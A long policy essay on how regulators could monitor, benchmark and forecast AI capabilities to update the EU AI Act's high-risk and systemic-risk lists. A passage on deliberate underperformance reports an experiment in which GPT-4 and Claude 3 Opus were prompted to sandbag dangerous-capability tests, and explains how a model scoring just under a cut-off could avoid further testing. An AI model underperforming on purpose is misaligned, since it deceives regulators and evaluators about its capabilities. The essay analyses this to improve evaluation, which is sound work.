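By 2023 the main proposals extended to information that customers could not see. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, argued that a government is well placed to fill gaps in existing monitoring because it has unique powers to obtain information from companies. A government could require developers to report computing power and training data in a standard format, and require cloud companies to collect the same details from customers who train models. If companies would not share information about riskier systems voluntarily, the law could oblige them to.

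The institute listed five categories to measure: the inputs to AI systems, facts about their data and models, how developers build and test them, their direct results (such as the number of users or accidents), and wider side effects such as pollution or people losing skills. It did not want one central office to collect all of this. The British regulators of medicines and health care, for example, already know the makers of diagnostic tools, so they are better placed to judge how AI diagnosis works in a hospital. But if hundreds of products in different sectors depend on the same general-purpose model, each regulator would have to question its developer separately. A central body could ask the questions once and share the answers. It could also notice when similar complaints from hospitals and banks trace back to the same model.

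In June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* suggested a smaller plan for Britain, with a team of one policy manager and two technical experts in the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. AI companies would voluntarily report to the team on each of their most powerful new models, including capability evaluation results and the computing power used. The first report would ideally arrive at least a month before training began, with updates during training and before and after release. The team would use the reports to advise regulators, security officials and the bodies that write technical standards. Two years earlier, Whittlestone had proposed monitoring based on what an ordinary customer could see.

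The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) backed the European Parliament's idea of a central AI Office that would monitor the technology and anticipate developments. Developers would have to notify the office or national regulators when they started large training runs. The briefing also revived a proposal from Parliament's industry committee for an EU Benchmarking Institute, which would work with national measurement authorities to create benchmarks and thresholds for safe AI. Large developers would partly fund the institute through a compulsory fee.

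The briefing proposed a mechanism in the law for extending the high-risk list's areas as well as its entries, based on incident reports, the AI Office's monitoring and complaints from people affected by AI. Members of the public could nominate systems, and the Commission would have to reply in good time with reasons. For example, tenants' groups could nominate software that wrongly rejected people for flats, and the Commission would have to explain any refusal to list it. A standing panel of citizens would advise on updates, and any change would follow criteria that a court could review.

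### Proposals since 2025

Recent proposals call for faster and more intrusive monitoring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. It recommends public funding for evaluators who keep developing new tests, withhold some test questions from developers and track performance on real work. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, with legal protection for employees who report problems. The aim is for governments to know when to restrain AI development before models become catastrophically dangerous. Yet the paper acknowledges that turning benchmark results into a level of risk is hard, and setting clear red lines harder still. A monitoring body could therefore receive all these reports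 and still not know when to recommend changing a regulatory list.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public institutions such as ministries, courts and regulators each monitor AI capabilities, instead of relying on one central body. Each would track how long AI systems can work on their own, which tools they can use and how reliable they are in its field. A court, for example, could quickly notice when AI became good enough to draft judgments. However, dozens of institutions would have to compete for the same few experts.

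The economic case for public funding comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Benchmarks lose value as models improve, because questions that every model can answer no longer tell the models apart. Someone has to keep writing harder ones. In the paper's model, a private company invests in a benchmark up to the point where

$$\alpha V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

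Here *B* is the quality of the benchmark, *V* its value to society, *I* the investment and *C* the cost. The left side is what the company gains from a little more investment, and the right side is what that investment costs. The share of the social value that the company can collect is *α*, which lies between 0 and 1. A government that cared about the whole benefit would drop *α* from the equation and so invest more. Suppose that updating a benchmark costs €3 million and is worth €10 million to the regulators and buyers who rely on the scores. If the company can collect only a fifth of that value, it gets €2 million and skips the update.

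The result follows from the assumption that *α* is below 1, which is reasonable because anyone can read a published score for free. The result supports public funding but not necessarily a new public agency. Esposito and Zhang recommend independent governance and public or "quasi-public" money, which could also go to an existing institute.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that, as an alternative to the public body, governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. Clark had proposed the in-house team in 2021. The paper presents licensing as a way to get technical skill that legislatures lack while leaving value judgements to democratic institutions. But licensed regulators would oversee the companies that pay them, and someone would still have to watch for products that no list yet covers.

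*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes supplementing national regulation with an International AI Agency to give governments assurance about AI development in other countries.

### Independence, money, access and the duty to act

| Proposal | Who measures | Information from companies | Funding | Link to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Board experts, drawing on public and academic research | Serious-incident reports | EU and national budgets | Board could propose changes to the annexes |
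| Whittlestone and Clark | Government team with contractors | Mostly what a customer can get | Government | Advice to policymakers |
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Three officials or secondees | Voluntary reports before, during and after training | Government | Advice to regulators and standards bodies |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, for the EU | AI Office and a Benchmarking Institute | Compulsory disclosure and inspections | Partly a fee on large developers | Evidence feeds a mechanism for updating the list |

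An in-house team would learn early which decisions were coming, but it would answer to ministers, who may want to attract AI companies to their country. A separate institute has more distance from politics, but it may come to depend on developers if they fund it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's precedent for charging developers is the European Medicines Agency, which gets 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates. A compulsory fee is safer than an ordinary auditing contract because a company that dislikes the results cannot switch to a more lenient auditor.

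Mulani and Whittlestone feared that companies might stop running tests that could reveal risks if they had to share the results, and the proposals don't fully resolve this problem. They suggested that the government give assurances about how it would use the information, but a body that exists to update a regulatory list cannot promise to keep its findings out of regulation. A legal duty to run the tests would stop companies from skipping them, though a company could still choose an easy version of each test.

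None of the four designs in the table has a trigger tied to measurements. Clarke and colleagues wanted reviews on fixed dates, whatever the evidence showed. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require the Commission to answer public nominations. The Commission would find either mechanism harder to ignore than a report, but it could still decide to make no changes.

### Objections and replies

One worry is that industry would capture the measures. Clarke and colleagues gave the example of a digital health adviser that is less accurate for one group of patients. Its maker could lobby for a fairness metric that hides the gap, or alter the test data until the gap disappears. They proposed letting the Board and civil society help write the specifications. Whittlestone and Clark replied that capture is more likely without a public body, since companies would then set the measures themselves. Their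 reply is persuasive about who should choose the measures, but less so about staffing, because the people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them.

Another possible objection is that a public body would duplicate existing trackers, such as Stanford University's AI Index or the model database of the research group Epoch. The Ada Lovelace Institute examined several in 2023. Some appeared only once a year, others relied on volunteers, and small organisations could not guarantee that they would continue. Epoch had to estimate computing power when developers did not publish it, and could miss unreleased models. These weaknesses justify a public body only if it has more access than the trackers have. The 2021 plan, with its ordinary-customer rule, would have duplicated far more of their work than the later plans. Where a tracker already does the job well,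 paying it to continue may be better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends expanding existing groups, public and private.

Cost estimates vary widely with the scope of the proposed body. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a team of three, which could read company reports but, they accepted, could not repeat many of the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared its proposed EU regulator with Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and argued that the EU body should get well beyond that because its market is much larger. Proponents answer the cost objection by suggesting pilots, which let a government find out what the work involves before it pays for an agency. Early budgets may still be too low. In a survey of regulators who had run "sandboxes", where companies try out new products under supervision,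 almost two-thirds had significantly underestimated the resources needed.

The hardest objection to answer is that measuring AI systems changes them. Whittlestone and Clark saw this partly as a benefit, because a public ranking of the fairest systems would push companies to compete on fairness. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that developers and their models learn to do well on the test without necessarily becoming safer. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran. If a hiring tool could avoid the high-risk rules by reaching a certain fairness score, its maker would have a strong reason to train for that score.

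The essay recommends that governments keep measuring, but use several evaluators with different incentives, have independent checks done regularly on whether each metric still tracks what it should, and set expiry dates for benchmarks that nobody has revalidated. Esposito and Zhang would publish a test's procedures but keep its questions private, since published questions soon turn up in training data. These remedies would slow the problem, but they would also add to the cost and make it harder for a company to check a result that counted against it.

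### What the final Act adopted

The Act adopted fixed review dates and gave the Board much of the role that Clarke and colleagues wanted. Article 66 allows the Board to issue recommendations on its own initiative about amending Annex III or revising the bans, though the Commission doesn't have to follow them. The Act does not reserve Board seats for monitoring experts. Technical experts sit mainly on the Scientific Panel, whose formal alerts concern general-purpose models and not the high-risk list.

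Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, but the Act does not create the shared incident database that the Cambridge and Oxford groups had suggested. Legislators also rejected letting the Commission use delegated acts to add uses outside Annex III's eight areas. The Act's definition of systemic risk for models includes harm to society, but a use must still threaten health, safety or fundamental rights to be added to Annex III.

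The 2024 Act included the AI Office that the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed. It also provided a form of the early notice the institute wanted, by requiring developers to report models that reach the compute threshold. It did not create the proposed Benchmarking Institute, and Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, in cooperation with measurement and benchmarking authorities. The Act contained no general levy on developers to fund the AI Office, and no right for the public to nominate a use and receive a reasoned answer. The institute had also opposed any filter that would let companies judge their own systems to be harmless, but Article 6 now contains one.

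Belfield and colleagues argued for independent testing, but the EU AI Act lets most providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess their own compliance. As a result, no testing centre will routinely examine the recruitment or credit-scoring tools on the list before they go on sale.

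## Measuring what AI systems can do

The AI Act relies partly on benchmarks to identify high-impact capabilities, but it doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what scores would qualify. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, recruited 15 outside experts to help fill gaps like this one. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, three of them (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) set out a procedure for deciding from test results whether a model has such capabilities. The proposal does not bind the Commission, but it is detailed enough for anyone to repeat the calculations.

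### From test scores to one number

The procedure starts with a choice of benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted tests that researchers already accept, that cover general ability, and that are public if companies are to test their own models. Running one should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. A test also has to be hard enough. They call a benchmark saturated once the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum score. They suggested six:

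- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with ten options each
- GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions that can each take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a collection of maths problems
- HumanEval, short programming exercises
- SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in published software
- MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks.

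The last two evaluate models as agents, which work through long tasks using tools such as a code editor. Both are expensive, so the proposal uses only a subset of each.

The worked example in the study's annex leaves out the agent tests and runs the other four on 33 models. That gives four scores per model, and the regulator needs one. Hobbhahn and colleagues get it by principal component analysis. Suppose that 33 pupils sit exams in four subjects. Pupils who do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so a single number, roughly "good at exams", captures most of the differences between them. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the four marks that spreads the pupils out as far as possible, and therefore loses as little information as possible. Before that, it puts the subjects on a common scale, so that one with widely scattered marks does not dominate:

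$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

Here *x* is a model's result on benchmark *i*, *m* is the average result of all 33 models, *s* is how widely their results vary, and *w* is the weight that the analysis finds. Once the table of 33 models is complete, *m*, *s* and *w* stay fixed, and the formula shrinks to

$$\text{score} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA} + 2.30\,\text{MATH} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

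with each result written as a fraction of 1. GPQA has the largest multiplier only because the models' results on it lie close together, so each percentage point separates them more. On the common scale the four weights are almost equal, between 23% and 26% each. A plain average would therefore rank the models in nearly the same order, and the authors offer a simplified version of this kind for a regulator who wants a method that most people can follow.

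The last step compares the score with that of a reference model, which the regulator would choose. The example uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It got 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 43.9% on GPQA, 47.6% on MATH and 90.2% on HumanEval:

$$1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 - 5.25 = 0.98$$

The study's own figure is 0.99, which differs slightly because the published multipliers are rounded. The same sum for Mistral Large, from November 2024, gives 0.93, so that model would fall just below the threshold. It beat GPT-4o by eight points in maths and did slightly worse on the other three tests. Four more correct answers on GPQA would have put it over the threshold. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached the threshold.

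The single score accounts for 69% of the variation between models. Most of the rest is unevenness in what each model does well, which the score doesn't show. For example, a model may be excellent at maths but mediocre at code.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops there. The next stage applies cut-offs of 40% on GPQA and 45% on MATH, and only models that pass it take the expensive agent tests. The percentages are illustrative. Stopping early is risky because a capable model can score low when a test is run badly. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro in the paper's example because it kept reaching its output limit before answering, so its testing would have ended at the first stage.

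The paper acknowledges that failure and calls the example a proof of concept. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a score of 73% on the hardest maths problems, far above GPT-4o. That score is surely wrong, perhaps because of the method used to fill in missing results. Such an error can affect the weights, which depend on the whole table.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by disturbing the data in several ways and comparing the new ranking with the old one. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding random errors of about five percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.91, which means that about 23 of the 528 possible pairs among the 33 models swapped places. Dropping any one benchmark gave between 0.91 and 0.93, and dropping two gave between 0.80 and 0.88. Calculating the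 weights from only three randomly chosen models still gave 0.81 on average.

The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable. But a regulator mostly cares about the few models near the line, and a tau for the whole list doesn't show how many of those crossed it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and other settings, a difference too small to be statistically significant with only 198 questions. A six-point difference on GPQA changes the combined score by 0.20, which is four times the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o.

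### Fixed and moving thresholds

In February 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues arbitrarily chose GPT-4o as an illustration. By July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They recommended updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months, so two updates would have been due since the study came out in October 2025.

A newer measure shows how far the field has moved. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *α* for each benchmark, from

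$$\text{expected result} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On this scale GPT-4o scores about 129. Epoch AI lists dozens of models released between January and July 2026, and the lowest-scoring, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scores 142. If the threshold had stayed at GPT-4o, practically every new model that Epoch tracks would count as having high-impact capabilities, including models for home computers. Epoch AI also estimates that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 can run models that match the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. However, small models may be tuned to do well on benchmarks.

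A fixed threshold like this gets easier to pass every year. The Act's standard is relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise as the best model improves. If it were set eight points below the top score on Epoch's index, it would have risen to 153.7 when GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the top score of 153.1 in November 2025, would have dropped off the list after five months.

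The eight-point margin is as arbitrary as the choice of GPT-4o. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points since January 2026. A slightly narrower margin would therefore usually exempt all open-weight models, while a slightly wider one would cover the strongest.

Moving thresholds can also change a model's regulatory status when its abilities haven't changed. Gemini 3 Pro could give an attacker the same help in April 2026 as in November 2025, but its rank had changed. A fixed threshold makes more sense for a particular harm, such as help with building a weapon, provided that someone has shown roughly what level of ability the harm requires. Nobody has shown this for GPT-4o's level of ability. A regulator could reasonably use a moving threshold for general capability, as the Act requires,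 and fixed thresholds for specific dangerous skills.

Saturation affects fixed and moving thresholds differently. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's scale and a slope of 0.21. If a model improves from 140 to 150 on that scale, its ARC-AGI result should rise from 25% to 72%. By the same formula, improving from 162 to 172 raises the result only from 97% to 99.6%, a gap that a few mislabelled questions could hide. A fixed threshold still works in this case, because a saturated test can show that a model is better than GPT-4o, but a moving threshold depends on distinguishing between the best models, which the test can no longer do. In the four-benchmark example, perfect results on all four would give a score of 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 by early 2025.

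Saturation or errors have since raised doubts about three of the six suggested benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought that HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September because models had saturated it. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" and estimates that 5% to 10% of its tasks contain errors.

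Errors in benchmark questions are a particular problem for thresholds set as a fixed score. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard maths benchmark. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Some models would have crossed a fixed threshold of, say, 50% without getting any better at maths. A threshold set relative to a reference model's score avoids this, but only if someone can still run that model on the corrected test. Companies withdraw old models, so this may not be possible.

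Replacing an outdated benchmark is easier with Epoch AI's index than with principal component analysis. The index can link old and new tests as long as some models have been tested on both, while the Joint Research Centre's method needs a new table, new weights and a new threshold. A drawback of the index for legal use is that Epoch AI recalculates all values together, so a model's value can shift slightly even when its own results have not changed. A company's model just below the legal threshold could cross it because a rival published new scores. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the ranking, funded the research paper behind the index, although Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

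If the Commission wrote the tests into a delegated act, every update would have to wait until the objection period ended, and tests designed to last six months could be out of date before they took effect. Non-binding guidelines would be quicker.

### Testing for harm, and comparing AI with people

A general capability score can miss a dangerous model. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) pointed out that a model with middling general ability may still be good at helping with a cyberattack. Vanschoren proposed two triggers for classifying a model as a systemic risk, one based on general capability and the other on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful output or behavior.

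Because these tests are expensive, Vanschoren also proposes testing in stages. Every model would take the cheap capability tests, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that did well on capability, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis would go on to the full safety tests. The last criterion is one of the few places where a method designed for general-purpose models considers how people will use them.

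Some risks have better tests than others. Vanschoren considered cybersecurity testing fairly mature, with benchmarks based on industry standards, but thought tests for manipulation and loss of control were still at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to hand over money, and it's unclear how well this measures the risk to people. AI Luminate, a broader benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail on more than 10% of its prompts.

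The second trigger may also not be independent of the first. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by Joint Research Centre staff of about 100 critical studies, describes research finding that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise with general capability. Developers can then present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. A regulator who added such a benchmark would partly be measuring capability twice, and might conclude that the most capable models were the safest.

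A different approach is to ask how AI compares with people. In June 2025 the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose incident database the Commission has used, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. More than 50 experts spent five years on them. They cover nine human abilities:

- using language
- dealing with other people
- solving problems
- being creative
- thinking critically, including about one's own reasoning
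- learning and remembering things
- seeing
- handling objects
- acting in the physical world as a robot.

Each ability has a five-level scale, with a short description of what a system at each level can do accurately and consistently. The top level is full human equivalence. Experts assign the ratings by weighing the available evidence rather than using a formula like the ones above. In the 2025 version, they rated AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

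Officials without technical training can understand these scales much more easily than an index value of 155. But because each scale has only five steps, a rating may stay the same for years while the technology changes a great deal, and the published ratings predate all the models of 2026. The OECD planned a full version after collecting feedback and setting up a systematic way to update the ratings.

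### Hiring and exam marking

Annex III lists software for filtering job applications and for evaluating learning outcomes, including exam marking. Nobody designed the measures above for these uses, and most provide little information about either.

A combined capability score is the least informative measure. If the model inside a recruitment tool rises from 145 to 155 on Epoch's index, the tool probably reads CVs more accurately. But it may still mark down applicants who took a career break to raise children, and no benchmark in the Joint Research Centre's set would detect this.

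Safety benchmarks come somewhat closer because a few test for bias. The best known, BBQ, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about short, ambiguous stories. A model that does so might also treat job applicants unfairly. But recruiters use software to rank real people for a particular job, and a model that avoids stereotypes in short stories can still rank applicants unfairly.

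Officials can also use the OECD's indicators to estimate which tasks AI could take over, by comparing the levels with the abilities that an occupation requires. OECD (2026) did this systematically for many occupations, while recognising that the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice. These estimates are relevant to one of the Article 7 criteria, how widely people are likely to use a system. If AI moved up a level in language and critical thinking, the Commission could expect more schools to try automated marking, but the higher level would not show whether the marks were fair.

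To find that out, someone has to test the use itself. An exam board could have the software mark 1,000 essays that two experienced examiners had each marked. If the software disagreed with the examiners no more often than they disagreed with each other, it would be about as consistent as a human. The board could then check whether the disagreements mainly affected one group, such as pupils writing in their second language. Results like these would be directly relevant to the Article 7 criterion on the severity and spread of harm.

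Tests of this kind are scarce even in medicine. Eriksson and colleagues cite a comparison of the available benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and none covered the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently. Many developers use professional exams instead. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* says that passing an exam is only a small part of what doctors do.

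Even a test on real cases can mislead. One AI system in the review seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays very accurately, but it had learned to spot the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A marking program could similarly reward length or neat paragraphs, and its marks would agree well with the examiners' until pupils learned this and changed how they wrote.

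A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* describes a review in which roughly half of the benchmarks test something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and accepted definition. Fairness is especially difficult to measure because people disagree about what it means. A hiring tool could accept the same share of men and women but reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, so it would be fair under one definition and unfair under another. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) recommends clearly defined tasks and metrics, and describes a role for policymakers in assessing which benchmarks people can trust. However, choosing a definition of fairness is a political decision that better documentation won't settle.

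### What common benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks are better suited to evaluating systemic-risk models than hiring tools, but they leave large gaps for both. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists capabilities to evaluate, such as offensive cyber skills, and "propensities", such as a tendency to make things up. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how well common benchmarks cover 13 of these capabilities and nine propensities.

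Prandi and colleagues collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Experts labelled a sample of 597 by hand, noting every capability and propensity that each question tested. The researchers then tried three language models on the sample and picked the one that agreed best with the experts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

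On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, and 31.2% for unreliable performance. A question can have several labels, so the shares overlap. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four systemic risks, using their own judgement because the Code does not link them:

| Systemic risk | Questions with any related label | Questions on the core capability |
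|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 (1.7%) | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 (0.8%) | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research; 5 on autonomy |

Judging by the right-hand column, the industry does not seem well equipped to measure manipulation, although Prandi and colleagues conclude that it is. Nearly all of the 88.2% comes from questions about hallucination and bias. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions where a wrong answer counts as a false statement, but getting a history date wrong, for example, is not manipulation. If only questions about manipulation itself are counted, coverage is about 0.3%.

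But the choice of benchmarks exaggerates the gaps. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio, a specialised biology test, but they did not include it among the six benchmarks they studied. They also left out coding tests, and they acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from outside specialists. The total number of questions is inflated too, because more than half come from MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Pro. The 115,700 questions counted for MMLU include about 100,000 practice questions from the download, while the test that companies report has only about 14,000. Gemini also missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts had assigned, so a count of 17 or 31 is approximate.

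Even so, a company could report excellent results on all six general benchmarks and produce almost no evidence about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for several kinds of evidence, including attempts by experts to make a model misbehave and monitoring of models in use.

### Leaked questions, weak set-ups and deliberate failure

Even a well-chosen test can mismeasure a model's abilities. The model looks too capable if it has already seen the questions, and too weak if the testers use it poorly or someone makes it fail on purpose.

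**Contamination** happens when test questions end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Eriksson and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from a programming contest website if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but none added later. This suggests that it had memorised the answers. Developers rarely publish checks for contamination. In a 2024 study of 30 models, only nine had published information about the overlap between training and test data.

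The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40% in September 2026, to make gaming harder. Secrecy conflicts with self-assessment, though, because companies can't run a test they aren't allowed to see. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could host hidden tests on its own server. That would work for new models, but each test run sends the questions to the model. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer could record them, so hidden questions also become less useful over time, though more slowly than public ones.

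**Weak set-up** means that testers fail to get the best out of a model, as with DeepSeek-R1. It matters most for agents, whose results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back their output. The Decoder reports that changing the scaffold alone shifted results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits for that benchmark in February 2026, scores rose significantly. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives examples of companies changing their methods between releases. Anthropic, for instance, switched between averaging five and ten attempts on GPQA, which makes its published scores hard to compare.

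Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator specify the test set-up in detail. On question-and-answer tests, the model would get no worked examples, reason step by step before answering, and take most of the tests in full three times. On agent tests, it would get at least a command line, a Python tool and a text editor. This isn't much of a burden, since Epoch AI already runs two of the suggested benchmarks in a similar way and publishes its code.

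A standard set-up makes models comparable, but it doesn't show the most that any of them can do. The authors accept this because their method needs only relative differences. For a dangerous skill, the maximum matters more, since a determined attacker will build better tools than the standard ones. The standard set-up also has to change as tools improve, and each change makes old scores no longer comparable with new ones.

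A company that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to make its model score badly on tests, rather than inflate its scores as in the usual kind of cheating. This is called **deliberate underperformance**, or sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on tests of harmless ones. The researchers could also train models to hit a chosen score. Under the staged procedure described earlier, a company could avoid further testing just by aiming for 64% on MMLU-Pro.

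Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation to prevent this, because a low score on a famous benchmark puts customers off. That argument is sensible for general benchmarks, but the incentive reverses for tests of dangerous skills, since no company loses customers because its model is bad at designing pathogens. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose anyone who did it.

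Their strongest safeguard is a repeat test. If the regulator uses the method the company claimed to have used and gets a much better result, the regulator's result counts. This would catch a company that reported false numbers or ran the test carelessly, but not one that trained the model to fail, because the regulator would get the same low score.

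## Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do

A test result describes a model on the day of the test, but a change to a legal list takes effect months or years later. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which the risks of a technology are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then the technology is hard to regulate. An authority that wants a rule in place on time has to start before the evidence is complete, so it needs a forecast.

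### How far AI moves while the law changes

Suppose that some measured ability doubles every *d* days and that an amendment takes *L* days to apply. By then the ability will have grown by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains the best-known series that could supply *d*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then try each task six times. METR uses the results to estimate each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people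 do.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current version of the series, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table applies all three to the legal timetable.

| Route | Length | Growth at 196 days | Growth at 131 days | Growth at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, from adoption, without an extension | 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
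| Delegated act, from adoption, with an extension | 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
| 2026 amendment, from the Commission's proposal to the start of the new ban | 378 days | 3.8 times | 7.4 times | 19 times |
| Delegated act with a year of drafting and an extension | 18 months | 6.9 times | 18 times | 71 times |

The year of drafting is a guess. At the middle rate, if the best model could handle one-hour tasks when officials started drafting, it would handle 18-hour tasks when the act came into force. Over the six and a half years between the AI Act's proposal and the start of the duties for listed uses, the length of tasks the best model can handle would grow by a factor of about 5,000 even at the slowest rate.

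These factors apply to software tasks and do not measure danger. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it reports that agents do worse on messy work than on the self-contained tasks in its tests. For a listed use such as CV screening, someone would first have to find a relevant quantity to measure, and its doubling time could be quite different. The calculation is much more relevant to systemic-risk models, where the concern is often long, autonomous technical work.

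### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation uses a series of past measurements to estimate either the capability level at a future date or when a chosen level will be reached. It takes little work, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Its weakness is that the forecaster has to choose which past rate of change to assume will continue.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes. By the end of 2026, the time horizon would reach about 22 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 44 hours if it doubled every 131 days and 120 hours if it doubled every 89 days. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show which of the three predictions was right. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured how long people took on just five of those. *AI R&D-relevant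 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 post by METR's researchers, reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

The trend also depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Higher estimates for newer models and lower estimates for older ones made the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

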